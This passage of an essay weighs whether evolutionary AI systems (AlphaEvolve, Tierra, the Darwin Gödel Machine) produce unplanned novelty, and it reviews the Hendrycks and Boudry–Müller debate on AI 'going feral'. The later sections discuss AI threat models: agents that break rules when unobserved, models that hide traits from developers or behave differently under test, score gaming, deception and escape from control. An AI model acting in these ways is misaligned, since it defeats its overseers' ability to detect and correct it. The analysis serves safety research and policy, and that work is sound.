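The models most often adjusted the program's numerical settings. Changes to the program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. The best program was usually only a few steps from the start, with a median of six on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming ones. Most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program.

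These systems therefore produce fewer new ideas than their scores suggest. Much of the progress may come from tuning. Pelleriti and colleagues also cite work where simple methods did as well as complex evolutionary ones.

### Whether the changes came from human code

A defender of the objection could adapt it to these results by saying that random changes achieve little and that the useful changes still come from people, because the model learned to program from code that people wrote.

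Much of this is true. Noise, penalties and gradual adjustment were standard techniques before AlphaEvolve used them to search for matrix methods. Human programmers had also built tools for viewing selected lines and replacing pieces of text before the Darwin Gödel Machine added such tools to its agents. By Dembski and Marks's measure, a language model gives the search enormous help.

On most of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve only equalled the best known result. Those cases are weak evidence of discovery, because the result may have been in the model's training data. The 20% in which it beat the record are much stronger evidence, since the model can't have copied an answer that nobody had published. In the version without evolution, the model was repeatedly prompted to improve the same starting program. If it had simply been reproducing solutions from its training data, this should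 have worked about as well as building on earlier attempts, but it didn't.

*Evolution through Large Models* addressed the same question by using robots from a simulated world that the model had not seen in training. The system still produced hundreds of thousands of working examples. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues think that SWE-bench was probably in the language models' training data and that Polyglot is less likely to have been.

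It also no longer follows from the adapted objection that the results were planned. The programmers whose code went into the training data planned their own programs, not a method for multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications. The person who set up the run chose the problem and the scoring method. Novikov and colleagues describe the same division of work, in which the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?"

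Defining what a system like AlphaEvolve should achieve can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve users, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scores that would lead the system to valid solutions. They planned throughout, but much of what they learned came from unexpected results.

### Selection, learning and directed change

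Biologists distinguish Darwinian evolution, in which selection acts on inherited differences, from the theory of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought organisms pass on improvements they acquire during their lives. Lo and Zhao add agent-directed evolution, in which a system produces and tests variants of itself and decides how many to try. They compare the speed of all three in a mathematical model.

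Each individual in the model takes one action with probability *f* and another with probability 1 − *f*. In each generation, the environment rewards the first action with probability *p* and otherwise the second. Individuals that chose the wrong action leave no offspring. A line of descent grows fastest in the long run if *f* = *p*, because it then spreads its bets in the right proportion. Any other *f* costs it some growth in each generation:

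loss = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

In Lo and Zhao's main example, *p* suddenly changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has an *f* of 0.6, and the rest have 0.4. The table gives the average number of generations before the population's loss falls to 1% of its starting value.

| Type of evolution | What happens to the individuals with the old behaviour | Generations |
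|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | They stay the same, and the better-adapted line outgrows them | 145 |
| Lamarckian | They learn 10% of the remaining difference in each generation and pass it on | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | They first try a variant that covers a random part of the difference, up to half, and then learn | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | The same, but they keep the best of ten variants | 3.9 |

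The Lamarckian figure follows from the fact that 90% of the difference remains after each generation. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the difference, so the loss falls to about 81% of its previous value each generation. After 22 generations, it is just under 1% of its initial value (0.81²² ≈ 0.0097).

Lo and Zhao prove that the three types always come in this order in the long run if learning is effective enough. But their model assumes much of the advantage. Every variant in it moves in the right direction, whereas nearly half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents could no longer edit code properly. The model also leaves out mutation, so its Darwinian population can only spread a behaviour that some individuals already have. It therefore shows how quickly a better behaviour can take over, but can't show whether random change can produce one.

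Real systems combine these types. AlphaEvolve selects among variants written by a language model but does not change the model during the run. TTT-Discover, a 2026 system, also adjusts the model's weights to the problem, so what the model learns carries over to later proposals, as in Lamarck's theory. The Darwin Gödel Machine is also Lamarckian, because its agents pass on changes they made in response to their own failures. The system is only partly agent-directed in Lo and Zhao's sense, because the researchers fixed the number of variants and the rule for choosing parents.

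Lo and Zhao also consider a test that rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose the best *f* is 0.6 but the test rewards 0.7. The agents approach 0.7 as quickly as they would have approached 0.6, and their test results keep improving. Their real loss falls until they reach 0.6, then rises and settles at about 28% of its starting value. Trying more variants only gets them to 0.7 sooner. A better-adapted line can still outgrow them eventually, because reproduction in the model depends on the environment, not the test.

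The mistake in this example is in the target, so a better source of mutations can't correct it. Systems that use language models to write mutations have raised their scores in ways their developers did not intend.

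## What counts as new behaviour

Defenders of the objection can accept every result so far and fall back on a claim that no experiment could refute. Evolved behaviour may surprise us, they can say, but it was in the search space all along, so nothing new has appeared. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. The designer's choice of representation fixes the set of all possible genomes before the program runs.
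2. Every genome that evolves belongs to that set.
3. Nothing that belonged to the set beforehand is new.
4. So nothing that evolves is new.

The first two premises are true of any evolutionary algorithm. The third depends on which of several competing standards for "new" we apply. Three cases help to compare these standards: Thompson's tone circuit, the 45-instruction parasite in Tierra, and the method that a program evolved by AlphaEvolve found for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications.

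### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and adds that a creative idea must also have value. As far as anyone knows, all three cases were new in history. But almost any random string of 1,800 bits is also new in history, so the requirement of value matters.

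Boden, a cognitive scientist, distinguishes three ways of producing new ideas. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity means finding out what is possible within the rules of an established style. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, which makes new ideas possible. For instance, chemists once assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms. Friedrich von Kekulé suggested that benzene was a closed ring, which led to a new branch of chemistry.

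In these terms, many people believe that a program can explore but never transform. Boden agrees that a program can't go beyond its rules, but points out that those rules may include some for changing other rules. In a graphics program that Karl Sims wrote in 1991, a person chose one or two of 12 images to breed from, and a mutation could put one whole image-making program inside another. The offspring sometimes looked nothing like their parents. The sculptor William Latham allowed only small changes, such as altering a number, and still got images he said he could not have imagined.

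One objection is that changing a space's rules is only exploration at a higher level, because the rules that make the changes stay the same. Boden answers that it still matters whether the space's original rules change. She admits that the boundary is vague, since even a trivial rule change allows something that was impossible before.

The 48-multiplication method came from exploration, because people had fixed its general form and asked for fewer multiplications. Boden describes a similar criticism of the BACON programs, which rediscovered laws of physics from old experimental data. Their programmers had told them to look for mathematical relationships, and thinking to ask whether nature had any may have been the greater achievement.

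The parasite is harder to classify. It stayed within Tierra's rules, so in that sense evolution was exploring. But every earlier program had reproduced with its own copy procedure, and the parasite had none. Thompson's circuit broke the rule that gates should switch fully on or off, but Thompson had already dropped that rule himself, so he transformed the space and evolution explored it.

### Novelty relative to a description

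Boden's categories therefore depend on which rules one has in mind. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, build this into their definitions. They start with a model, which describes a system as made up of certain types of thing, and a meta-model, which supplies the concepts for writing such descriptions, much as a key does for a map. They then define three levels of novelty:

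- **Variation** fits the existing model. Examples are a flipped bit in a genome of fixed length or a longer beak on a finch.
- **Innovation** requires a new type in the model, such as a new species in an ecosystem.
- **Emergence** requires a new concept in the meta-model, such as "organism made of many cells" in a description that had only single cells.

The same result can be a mere variation under one description and something more under another.

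| Result | Description under which it is only a variation | Description that it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Tone circuit | Settings of 1,800 bits | Logic gates that affect each other only through their connections |
| Tierra's parasite | Strings made from 32 instructions | Programs that copy themselves with their own code |
| 48-multiplication method | Lists of weights for multiplying two matrices | None that mathematicians were using |

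The fallback position uses the descriptions in the middle column. They are accurate, but a list of the instructions in Tierra's memory leaves out hosts and parasites, and therefore most of what Ray wanted to explain.

If novelty depends on the description, one could get any answer by choosing the right description. To limit this, Banzhaf and colleagues distinguish between the engineering model, which people use to write the software, and the scientific model, which an observer makes after watching it run. To test whether simple rules can produce some property, researchers should leave that property out of the engineering model and see whether an observer has to include it in the scientific model. Tierra's design included instructions, templates and a reaper, but no separate category for parasites, so the parasite is new by this test. AlphaEvolve's score already included the number of multiplications,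 so the 48-multiplication method only improved a number that people were already measuring. It is the least novel of the three results by this standard, although it has the clearest practical value.

Researchers also disagree about whether repeated cases count as emergence. Banzhaf and colleagues count only the first appearance of a new concept, because they then add it to the meta-model. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, instead compares everything with the initial description. He argues that later examples should count too, because each one opens up further possibilities.

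A person or an AI system could judge whether behaviour is new. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) describes AI systems that both vary data and assess how novel and interesting the results are. Their assessments would presumably depend on their training data.

### Behaviour that only simulation can reveal

Under the standard Bedau (1997) proposes in *Weak Emergence*, a large-scale property of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the system's external conditions and the rules for its parts, but can be derived only by simulation. The external conditions include the starting state and any random events.

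His simplest example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows irregularly for 1,103 steps and then settles within an area of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to work through the steps.

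Bedau also describes an evolutionary example in which simulated agents searched for resources. Each agent had genes that determined how it responded to its surroundings, and a gene for its own mutation rate. In typical runs, the mutation rates fell to between about one in 1,000 and one in 100, and the population became better at gathering resources. In one run, the researchers scrambled all the genes for behaviour at step 333,333. The average mutation rate rose sharply, then fell again as the population recovered. The programmers had set how often the mutation-rate gene itself mutated, but had not chosen the rates that evolved.

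The appearance of parasites in a particular run of Tierra is probably weakly emergent. The behaviour of Thompson's circuit probably is too, but the relevant rules are the chip's physics, since the 1,800 bits alone do not determine what the circuit does. The 48-multiplication method is different because anyone can establish that it works by checking the equations, without repeating AlphaEvolve's search.

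Weak emergence is also a poor test of newness. If someone repeats a run of Tierra with the same random numbers, the same parasite appears at the same step and is just as weakly emergent the second time, though it is no longer new. Bedau accepts that the category is very broad and may include a knife's ability to slice bread.

Bedau intends weak emergence to be a fact about the system that doesn't depend on what people know. On his account, even an imaginary calculator of enormous speed would have to simulate the system to derive its behaviour, but he admits he has no proof of this for the R pentomino. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* mentions an objection, from Wilson among others, that a definition based on what one can derive is really about knowledge. The objection matters less for someone who wants to predict an evolved behaviour, because they will need to run the simulation either way.

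### The Lovelace test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci wanted a stricter standard than surprise. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), they proposed that a machine passes if it meets three conditions:

- It produces some output.
- The output comes from a process that the machine can repeat, so it is not a fluke such as a hardware error.
- The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it.

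Thompson's circuit comes close to passing the test. It worked repeatedly, but Thompson could not say exactly how it measured time. The 45-instruction parasite fails, because Ray traced it to a single flipped bit. The 79-instruction programs that resisted parasites do better, because Ray could not explain their resistance. But this result reflects the difficulty of the analysis more than novelty, since the programs would also fail if someone explained their resistance.

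The 48-multiplication method also fails the test, because researchers can read the 15 changes that led to it and see what each one does. The language model that suggested the changes might pass, depending on how detailed an explanation the test requires. Engineers can explain in general how such a model produces text, but not why its billions of weights led to one particular suggestion.

If a designer cannot explain a behaviour even after seeing it, that is strong evidence that they did not plan it. People can often explain afterwards what they had not foreseen, so a designer's ability to explain a behaviour is little evidence that they planned it.

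### What undecidability proves

Some defenders of digital evolution appeal to mathematical limits on prediction. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer. It would run forever if the answer was "stops" and stop if the answer was "runs forever", so the checker would be wrong either way.

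In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. EQU, the function that evolved in Avida, is an example. For any program P, one could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then performs EQU. The new program performs EQU if and only if P stops. A perfect detector of EQU programs would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

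Lehman and colleagues rely on a result of this kind when they argue that many programs are unpredictable without running them. But Turing and Rice proved only that no single method works for all programs, and particular programs may still be easy to predict. Their theorems also assume unlimited memory. A computer with *N* bits of memory has at most 2ᴺ states, so if it runs without outside input for more than 2ᴺ steps, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. A program could therefore determine in principle whether the computer will stop, although 2ᴺ steps is far too long to wait for a computer of any useful size.

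These theorems also don't show that simulation is the only way to find out what a program will do. Banzhaf and colleagues mention related proofs that some problems need far more steps than others, whatever method is used. Some long calculations therefore have no drastic shortcut, but showing that Tierra is one of them would require a separate proof.

Being unpredictable doesn't make a result new either. Nobody can currently say what the 10³⁰th decimal digit of pi is, but it will be one of the ten familiar digits. A new thing can also be predictable, since an architect may foresee every detail of a building that is unlike any before it.

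### Chemistry and the library of all books

Premise 3 would apply to genomes as well as software. DNA has four letters, and chemistry determines how they can join, so the set of all DNA sequences of a given length was fixed before life began. If belonging to such a set prevents something from being new, no genome has ever been new, including that of the first animal with eyes.

The same is true of books. In his story *The Library of Babel* (1941), Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library of every possible 410-page book with 40 lines to a page, about 80 characters to a line and an alphabet of 25 symbols. That makes about 1,312,000 characters per book and 25^1,312,000 books, a number with more than 1.8 million digits. The library contains every future novel that fits this format, so by premise 3 none of them will be new.

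A short program could print the whole library, given enough time, but its author would not have written the novels in it. The hard part is picking one out. The library has a book for every possible string of characters, so a catalogue number that identifies one book must be about 6.1 million bits long, which is as much information as an arbitrary book contains. Knowing only that a novel is somewhere in the library provides none of that information.

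Thompson's chip had about 10⁵⁴² possible configurations, and his algorithm tested at most 250,000 of them. He could define the whole set without knowing which configurations would tell two tones apart. His fitness function helped find one through selection, so its help does not support an argument based on the search space alone.

Premise 3 rests on a confusion between what is possible and what exists. People ordinarily call a thing new when someone or something first produces it, however long it has been possible. A defender of the premise could consistently insist that novels and eyes are not new either, but the objection would then no longer be specific to software.

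A defender could also say that a finite search space must run out eventually, and Banzhaf and colleagues suspect that this is true of any finite system. If each unit at one level consists of ten units from the level below, a unit six levels up needs a million basic ones, so a computer's memory soon limits how many levels can form. But they raise the same doubt about the physical world, which may also be finite. They call a system effectively open-ended if it still has room for novelty.

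### Cariani's fixed primitives

To rescue the fallback, its defenders need a relevant difference between software and chemistry. Peter Cariani, who has written on how biological and artificial systems acquire new senses, offers one. Boden attributes the argument to him and to the biologist Howard Pattee. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A program's rules fix its basic operations and the kinds of data it can take in.
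2. Evolution inside the program can only recombine these primitives.
3. A physical device interacts with the world through all its properties, including those that nobody chose.
4. A change to a physical device can therefore make it sensitive to something for the first time, while a simulation can never gain such a capacity.

The main example is the first light sensor. Light existed before any organism could detect it, and a bodily change then made it part of some organism's environment. A simulated creature cannot evolve a light sensor if its programmer left light out of the simulation.

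Cariani also studied a device that the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask built in the 1950s. Pask passed electric current through a solution of metal salts, which made metallic threads grow between the electrodes. He increased the current when the threads responded to sound. They developed into a simple ear that could distinguish two tones, although nobody had designed a part for hearing.

Boden replies with the example of the evolved radio, in which an evolutionary algorithm produced a new kind of sensor. The example refutes the claim that no AI system can do so, but it also fits Cariani's distinction because the circuit was physical. Boden concedes that such results may depend on too many accidents for anyone to produce a new sensor on purpose.

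Cariani is right about pure simulations, since no mutation will give a program in Tierra a 33rd instruction. It is less clear that a capacity must involve a new primitive to be new. Taylor distinguishes combinations that only give more of what each part already provides, such as batteries connected in a row, from those that create functions the parts lack, such as an algorithm built from simple instructions. He also gives the example of rhodopsin, a light-sensitive protein made from the same set of amino acids as other proteins, so even the light sensor came partly from recombining old units.

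Cariani could answer that this recombination worked only because physics already connected the protein's structure to light, and that a closed program has no such hidden connections. That difference is real, but it doesn't support premise 3, because the physical connection also existed beforehand. Taylor says of biology that the "extra space was always there" in the laws of physics and chemistry, so a new kind of organism shows that our description was incomplete.

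Cariani defined emergence as a departure from an observer's model of a device. The code gives a simulation's designer a model that never fails, while nobody has an equally complete model of a cell or a silicon chip. Cariani can still rely on that difference to distinguish physical systems from simulations. But Ray had the complete rules of his simulation, Tierra, and did not know from them what would evolve.

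### Uses that nobody can list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Stuart Kauffman, Andrea Roli and Johannes Jaeger base their argument on the different uses an object can have. An engine block is part of an engine, but it can also be the frame of a tractor, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. Traits also gain new uses as they evolve. Lehman and colleagues mention a leading theory that feathers first kept dinosaurs warm and only later helped animals fly.

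The argument has four steps:

1. What a thing can be used for depends on the goals and situation of the organism that uses it, as well as on the thing itself.
2. No procedure can list all the uses of a thing, or deduce the next use from the earlier ones.
3. An algorithm works within possibilities that its description fixes in advance.
4. So no algorithm can find new uses in the open-ended way that organisms do.

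The second step is plausible, since nobody knows what a complete list of uses would look like. But the conclusion follows only if a system must list a use before finding it. Organisms do not need to do this, and neither did Tierra, whose parasites came to use their neighbours' copy procedures although no part of the system listed such uses.

Kauffman and his colleagues could answer that someone could in principle list Tierra's finite set of memory states, while nobody can list all biological functions. But this compares genomes in Tierra with functions in biology. One can also list all DNA sequences up to a given length. Neither list would include "flies" or "lives as a parasite", because these depend on how something interacts with its surroundings. A researcher could search Tierra's states for parasites, but would first need the concept of a parasite.

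A stronger answer is that Tierra's programs don't use anything, because they have no goals. Kauffman, Roli and Jaeger believe that organisms have goals because they build and maintain themselves, whereas a program relies on a computer that others maintain. That may be an important difference between programs and living things, but it concerns whether programs are agents, and a system could produce new behaviour without being an agent.

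Physical evolution also has more properties to work with. A bone has weight, strength and chemical properties, and any of these may become useful later. Taylor points out that the parts in most simulated worlds rarely have several kinds of property. But this is a difference of degree, and designers can reduce it by building richer simulated worlds.

A designer can connect evolving programs to the real world. Taylor suggests giving them access to the internet, where programs that trade stocks, for example, might discover new sources of data. The designer would still fix the set of possible genomes, but would no longer know everything the programs might respond to.

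## Whether AI systems could evolve in unplanned ways

After developers choose which AI models to keep and release, other people retrain those models or build agents around them, and the resulting versions compete for users. The objection confuses whether unplanned traits can arise among the copies with whether people control which copies get copied again.

Layzell controlled which circuits his computer copied and still got an unplanned radio, but he could discard it. In Tierra, nobody chose which programs to copy, so parasites spread for as long as they found hosts. Controlling the copying doesn't prevent unplanned traits, but it strongly influences which of them last.

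*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022) argues that computers cannot evolve to replace humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human intervention, and keep getting better at it. That may be a fair condition for replacing humans, but it is too strict for evolving an unplanned trait, since Layzell's circuits evolved one without being able to copy themselves.

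### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks that people will lose control of the copying even while they are nominally in charge. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), he argues as follows:

1. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, pass on their features and differ in how well they survive and spread. AI systems meet these conditions.
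2. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken safety measures, so natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. The exceptions, such as cooperation among relatives, are unlikely to protect humans from AI.
4. So the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI system can behave selfishly without a selfish motive, for example by helping people build more intelligent systems that they understand less well.

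Hendrycks illustrates the second step with the rules that companies might give their agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and also break the law when nobody will notice. It will therefore tend to do better, and other companies will copy the design. Hendrycks adds that AI systems might one day develop their own successors, with several generations passing in minutes, which would leave people little time to react.

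The advantage of breaking rules depends on how often someone notices. Suppose that a rule-breaking agent gets a fraction *g* more copies than an honest one in each round, but that inspectors catch and withdraw a fraction *d* of the rule-breakers. The rule-breakers gain on the honest agents only if

(1 + *g*)(1 − *d*) > 1, or *d* < *g*/(1 + *g*).

Whether rule-breaking agents outnumber honest ones depends on inspection as well as competition. If breaking rules lets an agent make 10% more copies in each round, inspectors have to catch about 9% of the rule-breakers per round to hold them back. If they catch 5%, the ratio of rule-breakers to honest agents rises about 80-fold in 100 rounds. If they catch 20%, it falls to less than a tenth of its starting value in 20 rounds.

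### Boudry and Friederich on domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

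Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated for now. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not emerge from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be gravely dangerous.

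AI systems that are "domesticated" in this sense can still be dangerous. An army that bred AI systems for lethality would have domesticated them, since it would choose which ones to copy.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. AI developers redesign systems in large steps and borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent become tangled and natural selection explains less. But borrowing can also speed up evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) notes that bacteria become resistant to antibiotics by copying genes that quite different bacteria have evolved. The case for domestication therefore depends mainly on who does the selecting.

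Hendrycks could reply that companies under pressure will select badly. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation became much safer even though airlines competed fiercely, because passengers wanted safe flights, regulators enforced standards, and accidents were expensive. For example, the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and engineers don't understand its inner workings well.

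They respond to the objection about lack of understanding by pointing out that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. But they also mention that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. The breeders fully controlled which potatoes they planted, yet a trait that nobody planned still appeared. Once they knew a variety was poisonous, they could stop planting it, which is an adequate safeguard if the first failure is small.

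An AI system might also understand what its developers are selecting for and hide traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich consider this argument nearly circular, because a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, the trait would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it.

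Ofria's experiment with Avida suggests how AI systems could come to behave differently under test without any intention to hide. Selection favoured programs that copied themselves quickly, but his test removed those that did so while being tested, which left programs that were fast only outside the test. The parallel is imperfect because Avida's programs copied themselves, while companies copy AI models. But if customers reward a trait that a safety test rejects, developers could end up applying the same two pressures.

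### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

On 20 April 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Evolvable AI* by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. Its abstract, reprinted by the Living Library, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The researchers give Tierra as one example of an ecosystem, and they expect selfish replication in such settings to lead to cheating, parasitism and deception.

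*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that AI could move from one scenario to the other, and that domestication is a poor guide to whether it will. Animal breeders selected for traits such as milk yield, which made no difference to their control over the herd. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people or escape control. The danger does not depend on AI becoming more intelligent than humans, the article explains, since the rabies virus manipulates its hosts without any intelligence.

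Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that developers lack a breeder's control. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter them. Even if the company selected for docility, a social media platform may select for engagement, and a criminal for the ability to evade filters.

They call for complete, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Partial control could make matters worse, because it selects for whatever gets past it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Likewise, in the inequality for rule-breaking agents, *d* falls over time unless the inspectors improve, because catching most of the detectable rule-breakers leaves behind those that are hard to detect.

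Boudry replied in PNAS with a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but thinks that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry exaggerate how close it is. The commentary condenses an essay he had published online as *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which appeared in Quillette in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*.

One of their examples was the Darwin Gödel Machine, which they said was edging closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies, correctly, that people controlled the process by choosing its benchmarks, since success on those benchmarks largely determined which agents had offspring.

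Boudry also denies that having many selectors creates an ecosystem. Thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without any central plan, and this was still domestication. Because people want different things, he expects them to breed many kinds of AI rather than one dominant, selfish kind. This is plausible for traits that only some users want. But a trait that makes a system look reliable to almost everyone, even if the system isn't reliable, could spread among users with nearly any of these preferences.

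Boudry points out that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI agents, since a chess program can only choose moves, while Hendrycks was worried about systems with access to bank accounts and authority over employees.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2 July 2026) that even breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their "phenotype", or observable behaviour. Tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures.

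Testing can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in every million uses, 10,000 independent tests have about a 99% chance of finding nothing, yet 100 million uses after release would produce about 100 such failures. More testing helps, but a developer who can only observe behaviour needs about as many tests as there are uses between failures. Even that assumes that test conditions match those in the world, which they did not in Ofria's experiment.

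In an online reply, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that developers will probably have to judge AI by its behaviour, and that this carries some risk, but says that breeders have always worked this way. That is true of breeders, but it doesn't make rare failures easier to find. A poisonous potato harms the people who eat it, while one model may serve millions of people at the same time. Because copies of a model are exact, developers who find a fault in one know that all the others have it too, but until then the fault goes unnoticed in every copy.

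Müller and colleagues also worry that deceptive systems could gain leverage over people and use it to spread. Boudry replies that current models only appear to deceive, because they learned from human writing and so produce deceptive text where a human character would. Boudry adds that deceiving people has no effect on a deployed model's future copying.

Selection doesn't depend on where a variant came from, so misleading answers can be selected for even if Boudry is right about their origin. If they raise a model's test scores, and developers keep the highest-scoring models, they affect what gets copied. Boudry's better point is that AI companies also retrain models when they notice such behaviour, which works against it.

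Part of the dispute is about how to act when experts disagree. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that people who apply the principle often ignore what they lose by rejecting a technology, and cites opposition to nuclear energy and genetically modified rice. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides agree on the policy most relevant to feral AI.

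### Whether complete control is possible

A more pessimistic argument, from online debates about AI safety, is that nobody could keep complete control over an AI system that no longer depended on people. It concerns a hypothetical system that maintains itself indefinitely, including by replacing its own worn-out hardware. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Such a system stores an enormous number of patterns, in its software and in the physical structure of its parts.
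2. These patterns vary, and some have effects that help to preserve or copy them.
3. Selection therefore acts on everything the system stores, even if it looks like a single machine with no rivals.
4. Any controller can detect and correct only some of these effects, so selection favours the ones it misses.
5. Machines can operate in conditions that would kill people. The uncorrected changes will eventually produce such conditions, probably within a few hundred years.

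On this account, evolution doesn't need random copying errors, because the system's own learning constantly creates new variants. Selection could also work quickly, since software can pass between machines without a new generation of hardware.

Critics reply that a well-designed system could correct its errors, for instance by keeping three copies of its goals and going by the majority. If each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks, independently of the others, two or more copies will be wrong about three times in a trillion. With five copies, the majority will be wrong about once in 10¹⁷ checks. Some critics also think the argument proves too much, because if selection always prevailed over design, no system could keep any goal except its own survival.

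Defenders of the argument accept that redundancy can protect stored data, but they are concerned with behaviour. Unchanged code can do something harmful in new circumstances, and there is no reference copy of the correct behaviour to compare it with. This answer has some force, since error correction protects only the bits. A controller that checked behaviour would have the same trouble with rare failures as any other tester.

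The argument is weaker on whether selection must overcome the controller's removals. An advantage is not enough for a variant to spread. If a variant gains 0.1% in each round and the controller removes 1% of its copies, it will decline. So one can deny evolution without assuming, as the argument's defenders say one must, that no variant ever has an advantage. The argument holds only if some variants gain faster than the controller removes them, and it includes no estimate of either rate.

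The dispute about timing depends on the same missing numbers. One critic accepts that a large enough system would eventually evolve towards its own propagation, but expects a superintelligent system to make so few errors that the effect might not be measurable before the sun dies. The defenders offer reasons to expect faster evolution, but they have not calculated its rate. They also extrapolate the growth in technology's energy use over the past 1,000 years to the point where waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable. This energy forecast would not show how strongly selection acts on an AI system.

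### What evidence could settle

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a response that PNAS published on 10 July, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose checking a system for five properties. Applied to Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the check gives these results:

| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine |
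|---|---|---|
| Makes copies without human help | Yes, each program copies itself or uses a neighbour's code | Only within a procedure that the researchers fixed |
| Passes on lasting changes | Yes, in the genome | Yes, in the agent's code |
| Has a source of variation | Random errors | Edits by a language model |
| Is under selection | For memory and processor time | For test scores |
| Can act on an outside environment | No | To a degree, by running commands |

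Tierra has the most autonomous copying but no access to the outside world. The Darwin Gödel Machine has some access but does not control its own reproduction. A system with all five properties would be much closer to Müller and colleagues' ecosystem.

Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing how each version's prompts, memory, tools and added weights descend from earlier ones. They also want firm limits, such as barring agents from obtaining cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and requiring that developers be able to revoke every variant.

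Such records could show how much control people have over the copying, which is one of the main factual questions in the dispute. Boudry thinks people have total control, while Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think they are already losing it where model weights are public. A researcher could measure the share of modified copies in use that a developer can trace and withdraw. However, people who download a model and alter it privately may not keep records, and developers have the least control over them.

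Researchers could also measure how often tests catch unwanted traits and how much those traits help a system to spread. For example, they could train known faults into models and count how many the usual tests find. They could also compare successive models to see whether more capable ones are harder to correct, which would be better evidence than the examples of chess programs or dairy cows.

Experiments could not settle some other disagreements. Whether breeding counts as natural selection is a matter of definition, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People also disagree about how much benefit to give up for protection against an uncertain catastrophe, which is a question of values.

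Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or authorisation, but they acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution. To evolve, the copies would also have to keep running, differ in ways they pass on, and compete for long enough to change.

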